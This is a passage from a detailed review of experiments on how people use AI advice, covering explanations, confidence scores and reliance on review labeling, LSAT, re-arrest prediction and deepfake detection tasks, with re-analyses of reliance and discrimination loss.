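On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's prediction and confidence did better than both the AI and people working alone. On beer reviews they averaged 89%, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people working alone. They outperformed people working alone by a relative 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on the LSAT.

The researchers detected no improvement in accuracy from explanations. People who saw top-1 explanations of beer reviews averaged 88%, slightly below the 89% of people who saw only the prediction and confidence (p = 0.24). The same comparison gave p = 0.22 for book reviews and p = 0.64 for LSAT questions. Adaptive explanations did no better, even when a researcher chose the highlights. On beer reviews, however, 70% of the people who saw the researcher's highlights rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the prediction and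 confidence.

Explanations may have added little because participants already had the AI's confidence score. On both sets of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. It was right on 96% of the more confident half and 72% of the rest. On the beer reviews, someone who followed the AI on the more confident half and used their own judgment on the rest would score about 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.89, assuming their own accuracy was 82% on both halves. People shown only the AI's prediction and confidence also averaged 0.89. Some participants described relying on confidence in this way, such as by accepting the AI's prediction whenever its confidence was above 85%.

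Bansal and colleagues then looked separately at the items the AI got right and the items it got wrong. On beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw top-1 explanations did better than the confidence group when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. They concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

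The book reviews don't fit this conclusion as well, because top-1 explanations raised accuracy by 5% on the reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants became wary after seeing the AI fail on reviews that most people found easy. In a sample of written comments, 30% of book-review participants reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT.

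### The law-exam questions, re-scored

In 2024, Guo and colleagues re-scored the LSAT task with an ideal agent that submits either the AI's answer or a person's unaided answer. This agent fails whenever both answers are wrong. An ideal agent that could pick any option would score 1.00 without the AI, because the right answer to an LSAT question follows from its text.

The pilot figures give a rough idea of the ceiling. If the AI and the person make their errors independently, both are wrong on 0.35 × 0.33, or about 12%, of questions. The ceiling is then at most 0.88, compared with a better-of-two baseline of 0.67. That leaves room for a gain of about 0.21, three times as much as in the hotel-review experiment. (The true figures will differ somewhat, because unaided participants in the main study may have done worse than those in the pilot, as they did on beer reviews.)

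As with the hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues had to estimate how people who saw the AI's answers would have answered without them. They had much better data for this here, with about 100 unaided answers per question instead of five.

The re-scoring confirmed the first two original conclusions. Every group that saw the AI's answers scored above the better-of-two baseline, and no explanation significantly improved on showing the confidence alone. But participants achieved only a small part of the possible gain between the baseline and the ceiling.

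The third conclusion changed. Participants in every group followed the AI more often than the ideal agent would have. But an ideal agent that had to follow the AI just as often, and could choose on which questions, would have scored nearly as high as an unconstrained one. The reliance loss was therefore small, and nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, which came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they used a coarser calculation to guard against overfitting.

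People could follow an AI too often and still lose little, partly because each question has four options, so two different answers can both be wrong. If people's wrong answers are spread evenly over the options, the pilot figures imply that the person and the AI disagree on about 53% of questions. The AI is right in 41% of these disagreements, the person in 45%, and neither in the remaining 15%. An ideal agent loses nothing by following the AI when both are wrong, so it does equally well if it follows the AI in anywhere from 41% to 55% of disagreements. Even at 60%, it would lose less than 0.03.

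Suppose a person follows the AI in half of the disagreements, which is within the ideal range, but chooses those cases at random. That person scores 0.66, about 0.22 below the ceiling. These numbers are illustrative, not Guo and colleagues' estimates, but they show why the choice of questions can matter much more than how often the person follows the AI.

### From less trust to better discrimination

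On the LSAT, lowering people's trust in the AI, for example by reminding them that it gets a third of the questions wrong, could not help much by itself. When the AI and the person are about equally accurate, someone who picks at random when to follow the AI gains at most about 0.02 by following it less. Almost all of the available gain has to come from telling good advice from bad.

Guo and colleagues therefore recommend explanations that help people recognize when the AI is likely to fail. An explanation could show how the AI's answers relate to the truth, whereas methods like LIME only describe how the AI arrived at its answer. They caution that discrimination loss can arise because people misjudge the AI's chance of being right or because they misjudge their own, and that correcting each error takes different information. They also caution that a change that reduces one kind of loss will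 probably affect the other.

Every group that worked with the AI saw a confidence score, which is the recommended kind of information. On the LSAT, however, the display rescaled the AI's confidence in its top two answers so that the two scores added up to 100%. An AI that gave 45% to its first choice and 30% to its second would have appeared 60% confident in its first choice. The large discrimination loss on the LSAT is therefore not evidence that an accurate confidence score would fail to help.

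The two diagnoses can both be correct. Bansal and colleagues tried to explain why the groups with explanations did no better than the group without them, while Guo and colleagues tried to explain why all the groups fell short of the ceiling. An explanation that makes people accept right and wrong advice alike doesn't make them better at telling the two apart. Bansal and colleagues wanted explanations that inform people instead of just convincing them. The re-scoring adds an estimate of how little people would gain if they only stopped following the AI too often.

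Other experiments suggest that an explanation can change how often people follow an AI without helping them choose when to follow it. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanations highlighted gender than when they highlighted task-relevant words, but those overrides were no more accurate. Casolin, Salim and Newell's *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared highlighted features, similar examples and a combination of the two in a study of 274 people. None of the three improved any of the study's measures of reliance compared with advice without explanations, and people who saw examples accepted more wrong advice.

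### The product reviews, re-scored

For the beer and book reviews, Guo, Ustun and Hullman used the 2025 framework, in which the ideal agent labels each review itself. They had the original predictions, explanations and answers, so they didn't need to recreate the explanations as they had for the hotel reviews.

Some of the explanations were quite informative alone. On book reviews, an ideal agent that saw only the top-1 explanation could obtain about half the value of the full text. But the explanations added almost nothing when the agent already had people's answers, which the framework defines as the answers of people who could see the AI's prediction but no explanation. The only exception was the top-1 explanation on book reviews.

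An explanation can be worth a lot alone but add nothing to a person's answer. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common. The full text can then be worth at most 0.50, so an explanation that provides half of that value lets the agent label up to 75% of reviews correctly. People who saw the prediction and confidence were right on 89% of the beer reviews. If their errors are independent of the explanation's, the person is right 73% of the time when the two disagree. The agent therefore always keeps the person's answer. The explanation would add value only if it were sometimes strong enough evidence to overrule that answer.

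This result depends on scoring by accuracy. A human-complementary value of zero means only that the signal doesn't help the agent choose between "positive" and "negative". In the example, the explanation still raises the probability that the person is right from 89% to 96% if the two agree, and lowers it to 73% if they don't. That would help someone decide which reviews to check again, and it would improve a Brier score.

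The measured effects of the explanations were tiny. Each number in the table is the change in accuracy compared with showing only the prediction and confidence, with its 95% interval.

| Explanation | Book reviews | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| Top-2 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.014) | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) |
| Adaptive | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
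| Expert | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |

Only the interval for top-2 explanations of beer reviews clearly excludes zero, and these explanations seem to have made people do slightly worse. This is weak evidence, because with eight intervals there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one excludes zero by luck. However, in the original pilot on beer reviews, people who saw top-2 explanations also did worse than those who saw top-1 explanations.

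### Could the researchers have known beforehand?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman claim that their framework, applied before the study, would have predicted that explanations would be ineffective. The calculation could have been done then, since it needs labeled reviews, explanations of them, and answers from people who haven't seen the explanations. Researchers can generate the explanations without participants, and Bansal and colleagues ran pilot studies that could have collected the answers. Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend running such a pilot and then choosing the explanations that add most to people's answers.

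Still, they made the calculation years after the results came out, using answers from the experiment itself, so it fits the results but wasn't a forecast. A much simpler argument gives the same prediction. People who were already right on 89% of beer reviews could gain at most 0.11 from any explanation. The contrast with the hotel reviews, where explanations did raise scores, doesn't settle the question either, because the two experiments also differed in how good people were at the task, how far ahead the AI was and whether people saw its confidence.

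According to the calculation, only the top-1 explanation on books could have helped. People who saw it gained 0.01, no more than people who saw the adaptive explanation, which added almost no information to their answers. But it also raised accuracy by 5% on the items that the AI got wrong. The AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews, so this alone would add a little under 0.01 to the overall score. The effect is in the right direction but too small to tell whether the calculation was right about this explanation.

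A near-zero value also doesn't rule out that an explanation helps people use what they already know. This matters less here than in many experiments because the answers were binary and mostly right, so the ideal agent had few systematic errors to correct. The prediction of no effect was sensible, but these reviews were an easy test of the method.

### Fok and Weld: can people check the advice?

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the original experiment, later offered a different account of why explanations so often fail. Their paper *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation can produce complementary performance only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer.

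Fok and Weld's main example is a maze, where the task is to decide whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI only answers "yes", a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws a route, the person can quickly trace it, accept the answer if the route is valid, and solve only the mazes where it isn't. The person and the AI together can then do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which no fast method of finding solutions is known but anyone can check a proposed solution quickly.

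Small changes to the task can take this advantage away. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that a route to one exit wouldn't help, because it doesn't show that the other two are farther away, but that the shortest routes to all three would. Even in the original maze, checking a route can show that a valid one exists, but finding it invalid doesn't prove that there is none.

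Highlighted words in a product review don't allow this kind of checking. A film review might open with praise for the special effects and end by calling the film terrible. An AI that wrongly labels it "positive" can highlight that praise, and the reader still has to read the whole review to find the mistake. In contrast, if an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm, a reader can confirm it from one highlighted sentence that says so in a trusted source.

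Research on human groups supports the same conclusion. A group needs only one member with the right answer to solve a mathematical puzzle if people can demonstrate the solution to each other. Fok and Weld contrast such puzzles with tasks like predicting re-arrest, where nobody can demonstrate the right answer in advance.

As evidence, they sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that explanations let people verify the answer in five of these, and recorded complementary performance in all five. Explanations did not clearly produce it in any of the other 24. In three of those 24, including both tasks they list from Bansal and colleagues, teams beat both the human alone and the AI alone, but they also did so without explanations.

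The split is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, knowing how the studies had turned out. One of their five successes, a trivia-quiz study, is also doubtful because Bansal and colleagues had listed it among the experiments in which the AI alone did better than the team.

Their classification of the LSAT explanations as not verifiable is also questionable, because the right answer follows from the text and a careful reader could in principle check an argument for it. In the small experiment by Cohen, Feng and colleagues, people who saw explanations by ChatGPT-5 did much better on LSAT questions than people who saw only its predictions, so the quality of the argument may matter as much as the task. The two-sentence arguments in the original experiment seem to have been hard to use for checking answers, since only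 2% of LSAT participants reported using them to validate the AI's answer, compared with 17% for the reviews.

Microsoft's design guidance page *Verification-focused explanations* recommends such explanations for complex visual reasoning and for factual questions on any topic. It warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their actual users.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject verifiability as a general requirement. They say it corresponds to usefulness only to the extent that the explanation directly reveals the right answer, and that Fok and Weld overlook the correlations among explanations, predictions and cases. In the earlier example with colored flags, a red flag signals only that the AI is less reliable on such cases. It doesn't let anyone check the AI's answer, yet it raises the best achievable accuracy from 0.80 to 0.833, which is higher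 than the AI or the person can reach alone.

In theory, then, the strict version of Fok and Weld's claim is false. But they also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, and expect a drawing of 90% of the route to help too because it makes checking easier. If any evidence about whether the AI is right counts as partial verification, the red flag qualifies, and the two accounts nearly agree. The reply also treats Fok and Weld's claim, which is about complementary performance, as a claim about whether explanations aid decisions at all. The hotel-review heatmaps raised scores without letting people verify anything, but the human-AI teams still did worse than the AI alone.

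The more important difference is effort. An ideal agent solves every maze without effort, so a drawn route has no value to it. The route could still count as human-complementary information if people often get the mazes wrong. But if people solve them correctly in ten minutes without the route and in one minute with it, the route has no calculated value unless the score includes time. Fok and Weld's comparison with NP-complete problems is about this kind of saving. Bansal and colleagues did not test for gains in speed either, though more than a quarter of the review participants who mentioned using the highlights said the highlights helped them read faster.

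Both accounts predict that explanations won't help much with the product reviews. Their predictions would differ for an explanation that adds a lot of information to people's answers but doesn't let them check individual cases. The closest example in this experiment was the top-1 explanation on books, which had a gain of 0.01.

### Judging reliance by the outcome or by the odds

Fok and Weld call the usual standard outcome-graded reliance. It counts accepting wrong advice as overreliance and rejecting right advice as underreliance. They object that it can count good decisions as mistakes. Suppose two people with identical records apply for a loan, and the AI gives the same advice about both. One repays and the other defaults. By this standard, the loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, even though the officer had no way to tell the two applicants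 apart.

The test can also miss large differences in performance. Fok and Weld imagine an image-labeling task with 1,000 categories. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people recognize when it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, would reach 82% with this AI. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, would reach 55%. Both accept the AI's answer exactly when it is right, so both have nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance.

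The usual test counts accepting wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person would have given a wrong answer alone. Casolin and colleagues describe a partial fix used by some researchers, who ask for an answer before showing the AI's. They can then measure how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong. This method shows how the advice changed people's answers, but it still judges each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right.

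Fok and Weld prefer what they call strategy-graded reliance, under which people should accept advice when, given what they know at the time, the AI is more likely to be right than they are, and should otherwise keep their own answer. In the flag example, the ideal agent follows the AI on green cases and the person on red ones. This is the best anyone can do with those signals, but it still gives the wrong answer in 28% of disagreements. All of these errors would count as failures of reliance under outcome grading, but none would under strategy grading.

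The best strategy depends on the information people have. If they know only that the AI has been more accurate in the past, they should always follow it, and the team can't do better than the AI. If they can recognize cases that are difficult for the AI, the team can do better because they can override it in those cases.

Fok and Weld state this as a principle. Guo and colleagues cite it as the closest precedent for their 2024 framework, which can be used to calculate the best rate of following the AI and how much people lose by departing from that rate. Calculating that loss changed the diagnosis for the LSAT. Following the AI too often accounted for little of participants' loss, even though they accepted plenty of wrong advice, which looks like overreliance when researchers judge by outcomes.

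The analyst still has to decide what the ideal agent could have known. Because there were only 20 LSAT questions, an agent that recognizes each one also knows whether the AI got it right, and the two standards nearly coincide. But participants saw each question once and learned the AI's result only after answering. The less finely the agent can tell questions apart, the more of the AI's mistakes count as bad luck and the smaller the discrimination loss.

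## Predicting re-arrest with an algorithm's advice

On the law-exam questions, people lost points mainly by following the AI on the wrong items, and very little by following it too often. The third experiment that Guo and colleagues re-scored in 2024 varied when people saw the advice, which might change how often they follow it. In that experiment, from *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), people predicted whether offenders would be arrested again. Some saw a risk estimate at once, and others saw it only after recording their own judgment. Nobody saw an explanation of the estimate, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help.

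### The profiles, the tool and the two groups

The profiles came from the records of 117,464 people sentenced in Pennsylvania's criminal courts. Each was a short paragraph giving the offender's race, sex, age, current charge and criminal history. Participants predicted whether police arrested the person again within three years of release or of the start of community supervision. This happened in 42% of cases, and the instructions included this figure.

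Fogliato and colleagues trained four kinds of statistical model on these records. All four were right about 66% of the time, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of re-arrest. They picked the simplest one that was well calibrated for both Black and White offenders, meaning that, for example, about 60% of the people it gave a 60% chance of re-arrest were arrested again. The tool also used counts of past arrests for particular crimes, which the profiles left out, but models without those counts were nearly as accurate. So participants had most of the tool's useful information and no additional information.

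Of the 1,438 Mechanical Turk workers who started the survey, about 900 failed an attention check, which left 531. They first judged 14 profiles without the tool and learned the outcome after each one. They then judged 25 profiles with the tool's estimate and without feedback. The 260 participants randomly assigned to one group saw the estimate together with the profile. The other 271 judged the profile first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answers.

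For each of the 25 profiles, participants gave a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no prediction. They could earn a bonus of up to 20 cents per profile, which depended on whether the yes-or-no prediction was correct for 12 profiles and on the Brier score of the probability for the other 13.

### The original findings

The researchers expected people who saw the tool's estimate at once to anchor on it, meaning they would stay close to the first number they saw. Instead, this group's final probabilities were on average 16.1 percentage points away from the estimate, compared with 13.3 points in the group that judged first. A small pilot study had shown the same pattern. One of the researchers' guesses is that people who have already given their own opinion feel freer to accept advice, while the others want to show that they aren't just copying.

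The yes-or-no answers didn't differ in this way. In both groups they conflicted with the tool's on 34.6% of profiles. Accuracy was 57.4% for people who saw the estimate at once and 57.6% for people who judged first. False positive rates, false negative rates and AUC didn't differ significantly either. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who wasn't. Guessing gives 50%.)

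These tests were strict, because Fogliato and colleagues set their significance threshold at 0.001 in advance. AUC was 62.9% in the group that judged first and 62% for all participants with advice, so it was probably around 61% in the other group. A gap of that size might well be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, which the paper cites, people who judged first predicted better. Judging first may therefore have a small benefit.

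The other main finding was that people had no fixed rule for turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers. To maximize their pay, they should have predicted re-arrest whenever they thought it more likely than not. But they also predicted it for 26% of the profiles they rated below 50%, including 44% of those they rated between 40% and 49%. Only 172 of the 531 participants always followed the 50% cutoff, and most didn't consistently apply a different one either.

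The mismatch between participants' probabilities and their yes-or-no answers affects any study that collects only one of the two. Converting the probabilities into yes-or-no answers at the 50% mark gives an accuracy of 59.2%, close to the 57.6% of the actual answers. But the converted answers have a lower false positive rate (41%, compared with 49%) and a higher false negative rate (40%, compared with 32%). Poor numeracy could explain the mismatch, and so could haste, since the median judgment took ten seconds. Participants may also have felt that missing a re-arrest was worse than a false alarm, although both errors had the same effect on their bonus.

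### Probabilities and yes-or-no answers on one scale

To compare the two kinds of answer, Guo and colleagues gave both the same score:

$$S(a,\theta) = 1-(a-\theta)^2$$

Here $\theta$ is 1 if the person was arrested again and 0 if not, and $a$ is the participant's answer. A yes-or-no answer is 1 or 0, so the average score for these answers is their accuracy. A probability can be any number from 0 to 1. Participants scored much higher on this scale when they gave probabilities, and Guo and colleagues concluded that people are better at the probability task than at the yes-or-no task.

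Much of that difference comes from how the two kinds of answer are scored. Someone who believes the chance of re-arrest is $p$ expects to score $1-p(1-p)$ by reporting $p$, but only the larger of $p$ and $1-p$ by answering yes or no. Reporting $p$ always has at least as high an expected score, because a probability lets people hedge. A person who knows only the 42% base rate scores 0.756 on average by always reporting "42%", and 0.58 by always answering "no".

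Comparing each kind of answer with its own no-information baseline is more informative. The original paper doesn't give participants' average Brier score, but their average bonus of $3.37 implies a probability score of 0.77, give or take 0.01. If the tool was well calibrated, its probability score must have been at least about 0.78.

| | Yes-or-no score | Probability score |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 0.58 | 0.756 |
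| Participants with advice | 0.575 | about 0.77 |
| The tool alone | 0.663 | at least 0.78 |

By this comparison, people did poorly at both tasks. Their yes-or-no answers scored no better than always saying "no", and their probability estimates scored at most slightly above the baseline. A participant who always answered "42%" and "no" would have earned an average bonus of about $3.36, one cent less than the real participants. Copying the tool would have earned roughly 25 to 30 cents more over the whole survey, so participants had little financial incentive to use it well.

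Guo and colleagues also compared people's scores with and without advice, which avoids the problem of different scales. Advice raised the probability score but hardly changed the yes-or-no score. The original data show the same pattern. In the group that judged before seeing the estimate, seeing it raised AUC from 60.1% to 62.9%, while accuracy went from 56.7% to 57.6%, a nonsignificant change.

They take these results to support the original finding that no fixed rule connects the two answers. The support is weak because people who followed a fixed rule perfectly would also score higher with probabilities. The direct evidence is the mismatch between each participant's two answers.

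Both scores measure how well people predict re-arrest, which is only part of a judge's decision. In the Pennsylvania data, judges incarcerated 68% of people charged with drug felonies and 21% of those charged with drug misdemeanors, though the re-arrest rates were nearly the same (47% and 45%). An ideal agent scored on re-arrest therefore does not provide a standard for sentencing.

### How much people used the advice

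Participants who judged first answered both before and after seeing the tool's estimate, so the published averages for this group can be used to roughly split the loss on the yes-or-no task. Their first answers conflicted with the tool's on 38% of profiles. In these conflicts, the tool was right about 62% of the time, but participants switched to its answer only about 18% of the time.

An agent that switched at that rate would score at most 0.64, even if it always chose the right cases. The tool alone scored 0.66. As with the hotel reviews, participants followed the AI too rarely to match its score, no matter how well they chose when to follow it.

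Choosing between the two answers can give an accuracy of at most 0.81, the share of profiles on which at least one of them was right. Participants fell about 0.23 short of that ceiling, of which about 0.17 is reliance loss and 0.06 is discrimination loss.

The real ceiling is probably much lower. Participants had no information about an offender that the tool lacked, and none of the four models could predict more than about 66% of cases correctly from the records. When a participant was right and the tool was wrong, it was probably luck in most cases, which no decision-maker could have anticipated. If the best possible policy is always to follow the tool, the shortfall is only about 0.09, and nearly all of it is reliance loss. Under either ceiling, participants lost far more by following the tool too rarely than by following it on the wrong cases, the reverse of the result for the law-exam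 questions.

Part of this apparent reluctance may be due to the tool presenting its advice only as a probability. The re-scoring converts that probability to a yes or no, so an estimate of 45% counts as a "no". A participant who read "45%" and predicted re-arrest may not have felt they were rejecting advice. When participants first predicted no re-arrest and the tool's estimate implied re-arrest, they switched about half the time. In the opposite case, they switched only 15% of the time.

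### Did judging first help?

Guo and colleagues claim that their analysis contradicts the original finding of no difference between the groups. The better-of-two baseline, here the score of the tool alone, was slightly higher in the group that saw the estimate immediately. Participants' raw scores were about the same, so those who judged before seeing the estimate did better relative to their baseline and ceiling. They also had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. The paper reports only the direction of these differences, without their sizes or a test of whether they exceed chance.

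The shift in the baseline is almost certainly due to chance. Asking people to judge first can't change what the tool predicts, so its accuracy can differ between the groups only because they happened to see different profiles. The room for such a difference was limited, since the researchers had fixed the number of correct predictions at 16 or 17 out of 25 for about 60% of participants. The remaining variation would typically produce a gap of less than one percentage point.

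A chance difference of this kind can still justify a correction, because a group with easier profiles should score higher, but the correction is tiny. The published averages imply that people were right on about 67% of the profiles that the tool got right and 38% of those it got wrong. If the tool's accuracy were one percentage point higher on one group's profiles, that group should score only about 0.3 points higher. The margin of error on the difference in accuracy between the groups is about 1.7 points, even if each participant's answers are treated as independent.

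Both losses are divided by the distance from the baseline to the ceiling, so a baseline that is higher by luck also makes the same behavior look worse. If that distance is about 0.14, raising the baseline by one point inflates both losses by about 7%. If the true distance is close to zero, as the accuracy of the four models suggests, the ratios become very unstable.

The claim about reliance has a more basic problem, because people who saw the tool's estimate from the start never gave an answer of their own that it could conflict with. As with the hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues substitute an answer drawn from those that other people gave to the same profile without the tool, and this experiment collected only about four such answers per profile.

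This substitution can make people appear to follow advice that they ignored. Suppose a participant ignores the tool and predicts "no re-arrest", which is also the tool's answer. If the drawn answer is "re-arrest", the participant seems to have switched to the tool's answer. Based on how often unaided people agreed with the tool, someone who never looked at its estimates could appear to side with it in roughly half of all conflicts, whereas people who made their own prediction first switched to the tool's answer in 18%.

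The two groups' reliance can therefore be compared only if the drawn answers replace the first judgments in both groups, even the one whose actual first judgments were recorded. With that replacement, there is little reason to expect measured reliance to differ on this task, because the two groups' final yes-or-no answers matched the tool's equally often. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect. The main text reports a lower reliance loss for people who judged first, but an appendix that repeats the analysis with a coarser estimate of the ceiling attributes the improvement to seeing the advice immediately. This may be a mistake in the appendix, since its results are also described as confirming the main ones.

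On the probability task, the claim agrees with Fogliato and colleagues' earlier finding that people who judged first ended up closer to the tool's predictions. It extends that finding by interpreting the greater use of advice as an improvement, because the tool predicted better than they did and moving toward it was generally the right response.

The framework fits probabilities badly, however. Its ideal agent must submit either the person's estimate or the tool's, while real participants could choose any number in between. On average, those who judged first moved 37% of the way toward the tool's estimate, and 29 of the 271 always chose the midpoint. Such compromises can score higher than either original estimate. If a person estimates 60%, the tool estimates 30% and the true risk is 45%, either estimate has an expected score of 0.73, but their average scores 0.7525. The ideal agent's score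 is therefore not a true upper limit for people who can compromise. It is also unclear whether someone who moves partway has followed the AI. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition would need extending to continuous answers.

The re-scoring therefore gives no good reason to drop the original conclusion about yes-or-no answers. Judging first brought people's probabilities closer to those of a better predictor and may have improved them slightly. People also took longer when they judged first, spending a total of 14.9 minutes on the profiles compared with 11.4.

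A better test would show both groups the same profiles, so that their baselines wouldn't differ. The missing first judgments are harder to supply. In a model experiment on re-arrest that Guo and colleagues describe, every participant judges all the cases alone before seeing any advice. That would record everyone's first answers, but it would also remove the comparison that Fogliato's experiment was designed to make. Researchers could instead estimate each person's first answers from the 14 profiles they had already judged without the tool.

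## Detecting deepfake videos

Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, asked people how likely it was that a short video was a deepfake, meaning that a neural network had altered someone's face in it. They then showed them a detection model's estimate and let them revise their answers. Every participant recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, whereas only about half did in the re-arrest experiment. Nobody saw an explanation of the estimate, so this experiment also tests AI advice alone.

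The model was the best of its kind in 2020. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) notes that neither people nor machines are fully reliable alone. In *Is this real?* (2026), an algorithm beat people on still images of faces, but people did better than an algorithm on videos.

Hullman's group re-scored the experiment twice, in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) and in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025). According to the second paper, the model's estimates carried about 65% of the available information value, people's unaided answers about 15%, and their revised answers about 30%. At first, this seems to conflict with the description of people and the model as similarly accurate in the experiment's original paper.

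### The videos, the model and the participants

The videos came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest that offered a million dollars in prizes and drew 2,116 teams. Each video lasts ten seconds and shows unknown actors saying something uncontroversial in a nondescript place, so viewers can't use background knowledge. The winning model locates faces in a sample of frames and classifies them. It was right on 65% of the 4,000 videos that the organizers held back for the final test. Half of those videos were deepfakes.

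Groh and colleagues ran two experiments on a public website. In the first, 5,524 visitors saw a deepfake next to the original video and tried to pick the fake without advice from the model.

The second experiment collected the two-stage judgments. It had 9,492 participants, of whom 9,188 found the website on their own and 304 came from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They saw one video at a time, drawn mainly from a random sample of 50 of the held-back videos, 25 real and 25 fake. The instructions said that half of the videos were deepfakes. Participants moved a slider from "100% confidence this is NOT a DeepFake" to the opposite, saw the model's estimate, and could then move the slider again. To study how people process faces, the researchers showed half of the videos upside down, with the face split horizontally, or with a bar over the eyes. These changes lowered recruited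 participants' accuracy by four to six percentage points.

In their 2025 re-scoring, Guo and colleagues mistakenly write that 5,524 people recruited through Prolific made the two-stage judgments. In fact, 5,524 is the number of visitors in the first experiment, who came on their own and made a single choice per pair. It is therefore unclear whether the re-scoring used data from the 304 recruits, the 9,188 volunteers or both. This probably matters little, because the two groups were about equally accurate.

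### The original findings

| Judgments of the 50 videos | Right |
|---|---|
| Recruited participants, before seeing the model's estimate | 66% |
| Recruited participants, after seeing it | 73% |
| The model | 80% |
| Recruited participants' answers, averaged for each video | 76% |
| Volunteers' answers, averaged for each video | 80% |

The model did much better on these 50 videos than on the full set of 4,000, where it got 65% right. Only 13% of the recruited participants beat it individually. Groh and colleagues' statement that people and the model were similarly accurate is true of crowds, because averaging everyone's answers to each video gave about the same accuracy as the model.

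The same applies to their best-known conclusion, that people with access to the model's estimates were more accurate than either people or the model alone. They support it by comparing how well the averaged answers separate real videos from fakes. The average of the revised answers did this better than both the average of the first answers and the model, at every trade-off between false alarms and misses. Individuals with the model's help were right 73% of the time, still less often than the model.

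People and the model also made different mistakes. Recruited participants recognized 75% of the real videos but only 57% of the deepfakes, while the model recognized 76% and 84%. The published scores for each video show that the model leaned toward the right answer on 40 of the 50 videos and toward the wrong answer on three. It gave the other seven a score of exactly 50%, which the researchers did not count as correct.

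Participants' accuracy rose by 10.4% after they saw the model's estimate on the 40 videos that the model got right, and fell by 2.7% on the other ten. Accuracy fell further on two extra deepfakes, of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, which used a lip-syncing technique that may never have appeared in the model's training data. The model put the chance that the videos were fake at 2% for Kim and 8% for Putin. After participants saw these estimates, the share who recognized the Kim video as a fake fell from 56% to 34%, and the share who recognized the Putin video as a fake fell from 70% to 55%.

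### From absolute error to the Brier score

Groh and colleagues scored each answer by the probability it gave to the truth, so someone who said "82% fake" about a deepfake got 0.82. This score, one minus the absolute error, rewards exaggeration. A person who believes a video is 70% likely to be fake expects 0.58 for saying so and 0.70 for claiming certainty. Guo and colleagues therefore switched to one minus the squared error, the Brier score they had used for re-arrest. Under this score, the same person expects 0.79 for an honest answer and 0.70 for claiming certainty. Participants had already answered without this incentive, but the ideal agent recalibrates their answers, so consistent exaggeration doesn't count against them.

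The no-information baseline is 0.75, the score for always answering 50%. Someone who answers 0% or 100% by flipping a coin is right half of the time and scores 0.5 on average, so Guo and colleagues are mistaken when they remark that the baseline is equivalent to a random guess. People who are no worse than chance can therefore score far below the baseline if they are overconfident.

To set the ceiling, the researchers needed a description of each video that a calculation could handle. They used seven yes-or-no labels that Groh's team had assigned by hand:

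- whether the video is grainy, blurry or dark (three separate labels)
- whether a face flickers
- whether two people appear
- whether a distracting shape floats across the picture
- whether someone in it has dark skin

The ceiling is set by an ideal agent that sees these seven labels, a participant's first answer, the model's estimate and the participant's revised answer. Each reported share (65%, 15% and 30%) is a distance above 0.75 divided by the distance from 0.75 to this ceiling. The model's share of the value equals its accuracy in the contest only by coincidence.

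### Why small differences in accuracy became large ones

The gap between 15% and 65% looks too wide for people who are right 66% of the time and a model that is right 80% of the time. Much of it comes from how the Brier score rewards accuracy. Suppose that the ideal agent hears only "real" or "fake" from a source that is right with probability $q$. It then reports probability $q$ for that answer and scores $1-q(1-q)$ on average. Its gain over the baseline is

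$$1-q(1-q)-0.75 = \left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The value of an answer therefore grows with the square of its source's advantage over guessing. A source that is right 80% of the time has slightly less than twice the advantage of one that is right 66% of the time (0.30 compared with 0.16), but its answers are 3.5 times as valuable.

The rest of the gap comes from the seven videos for which the model's estimate was 50%. The original paper counts them as misses. An ideal agent treats them as cases where the estimate provides little information, and can then trust the other 43 estimates much more, because 93% of them are on the correct side of 50%.

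The table compares the reported shares with this simple calculation, assuming that the ceiling is close to a perfect score of 1.

| Source | Right when it leans one way | Share of value from "real" or "fake" alone | Share reported by Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, unaided | 66% | 10% | about 15% |
| People, after seeing the estimate | 73% | 21% | about 30% |
| The model | 93% (of 43 videos) | 64% | about 65% |

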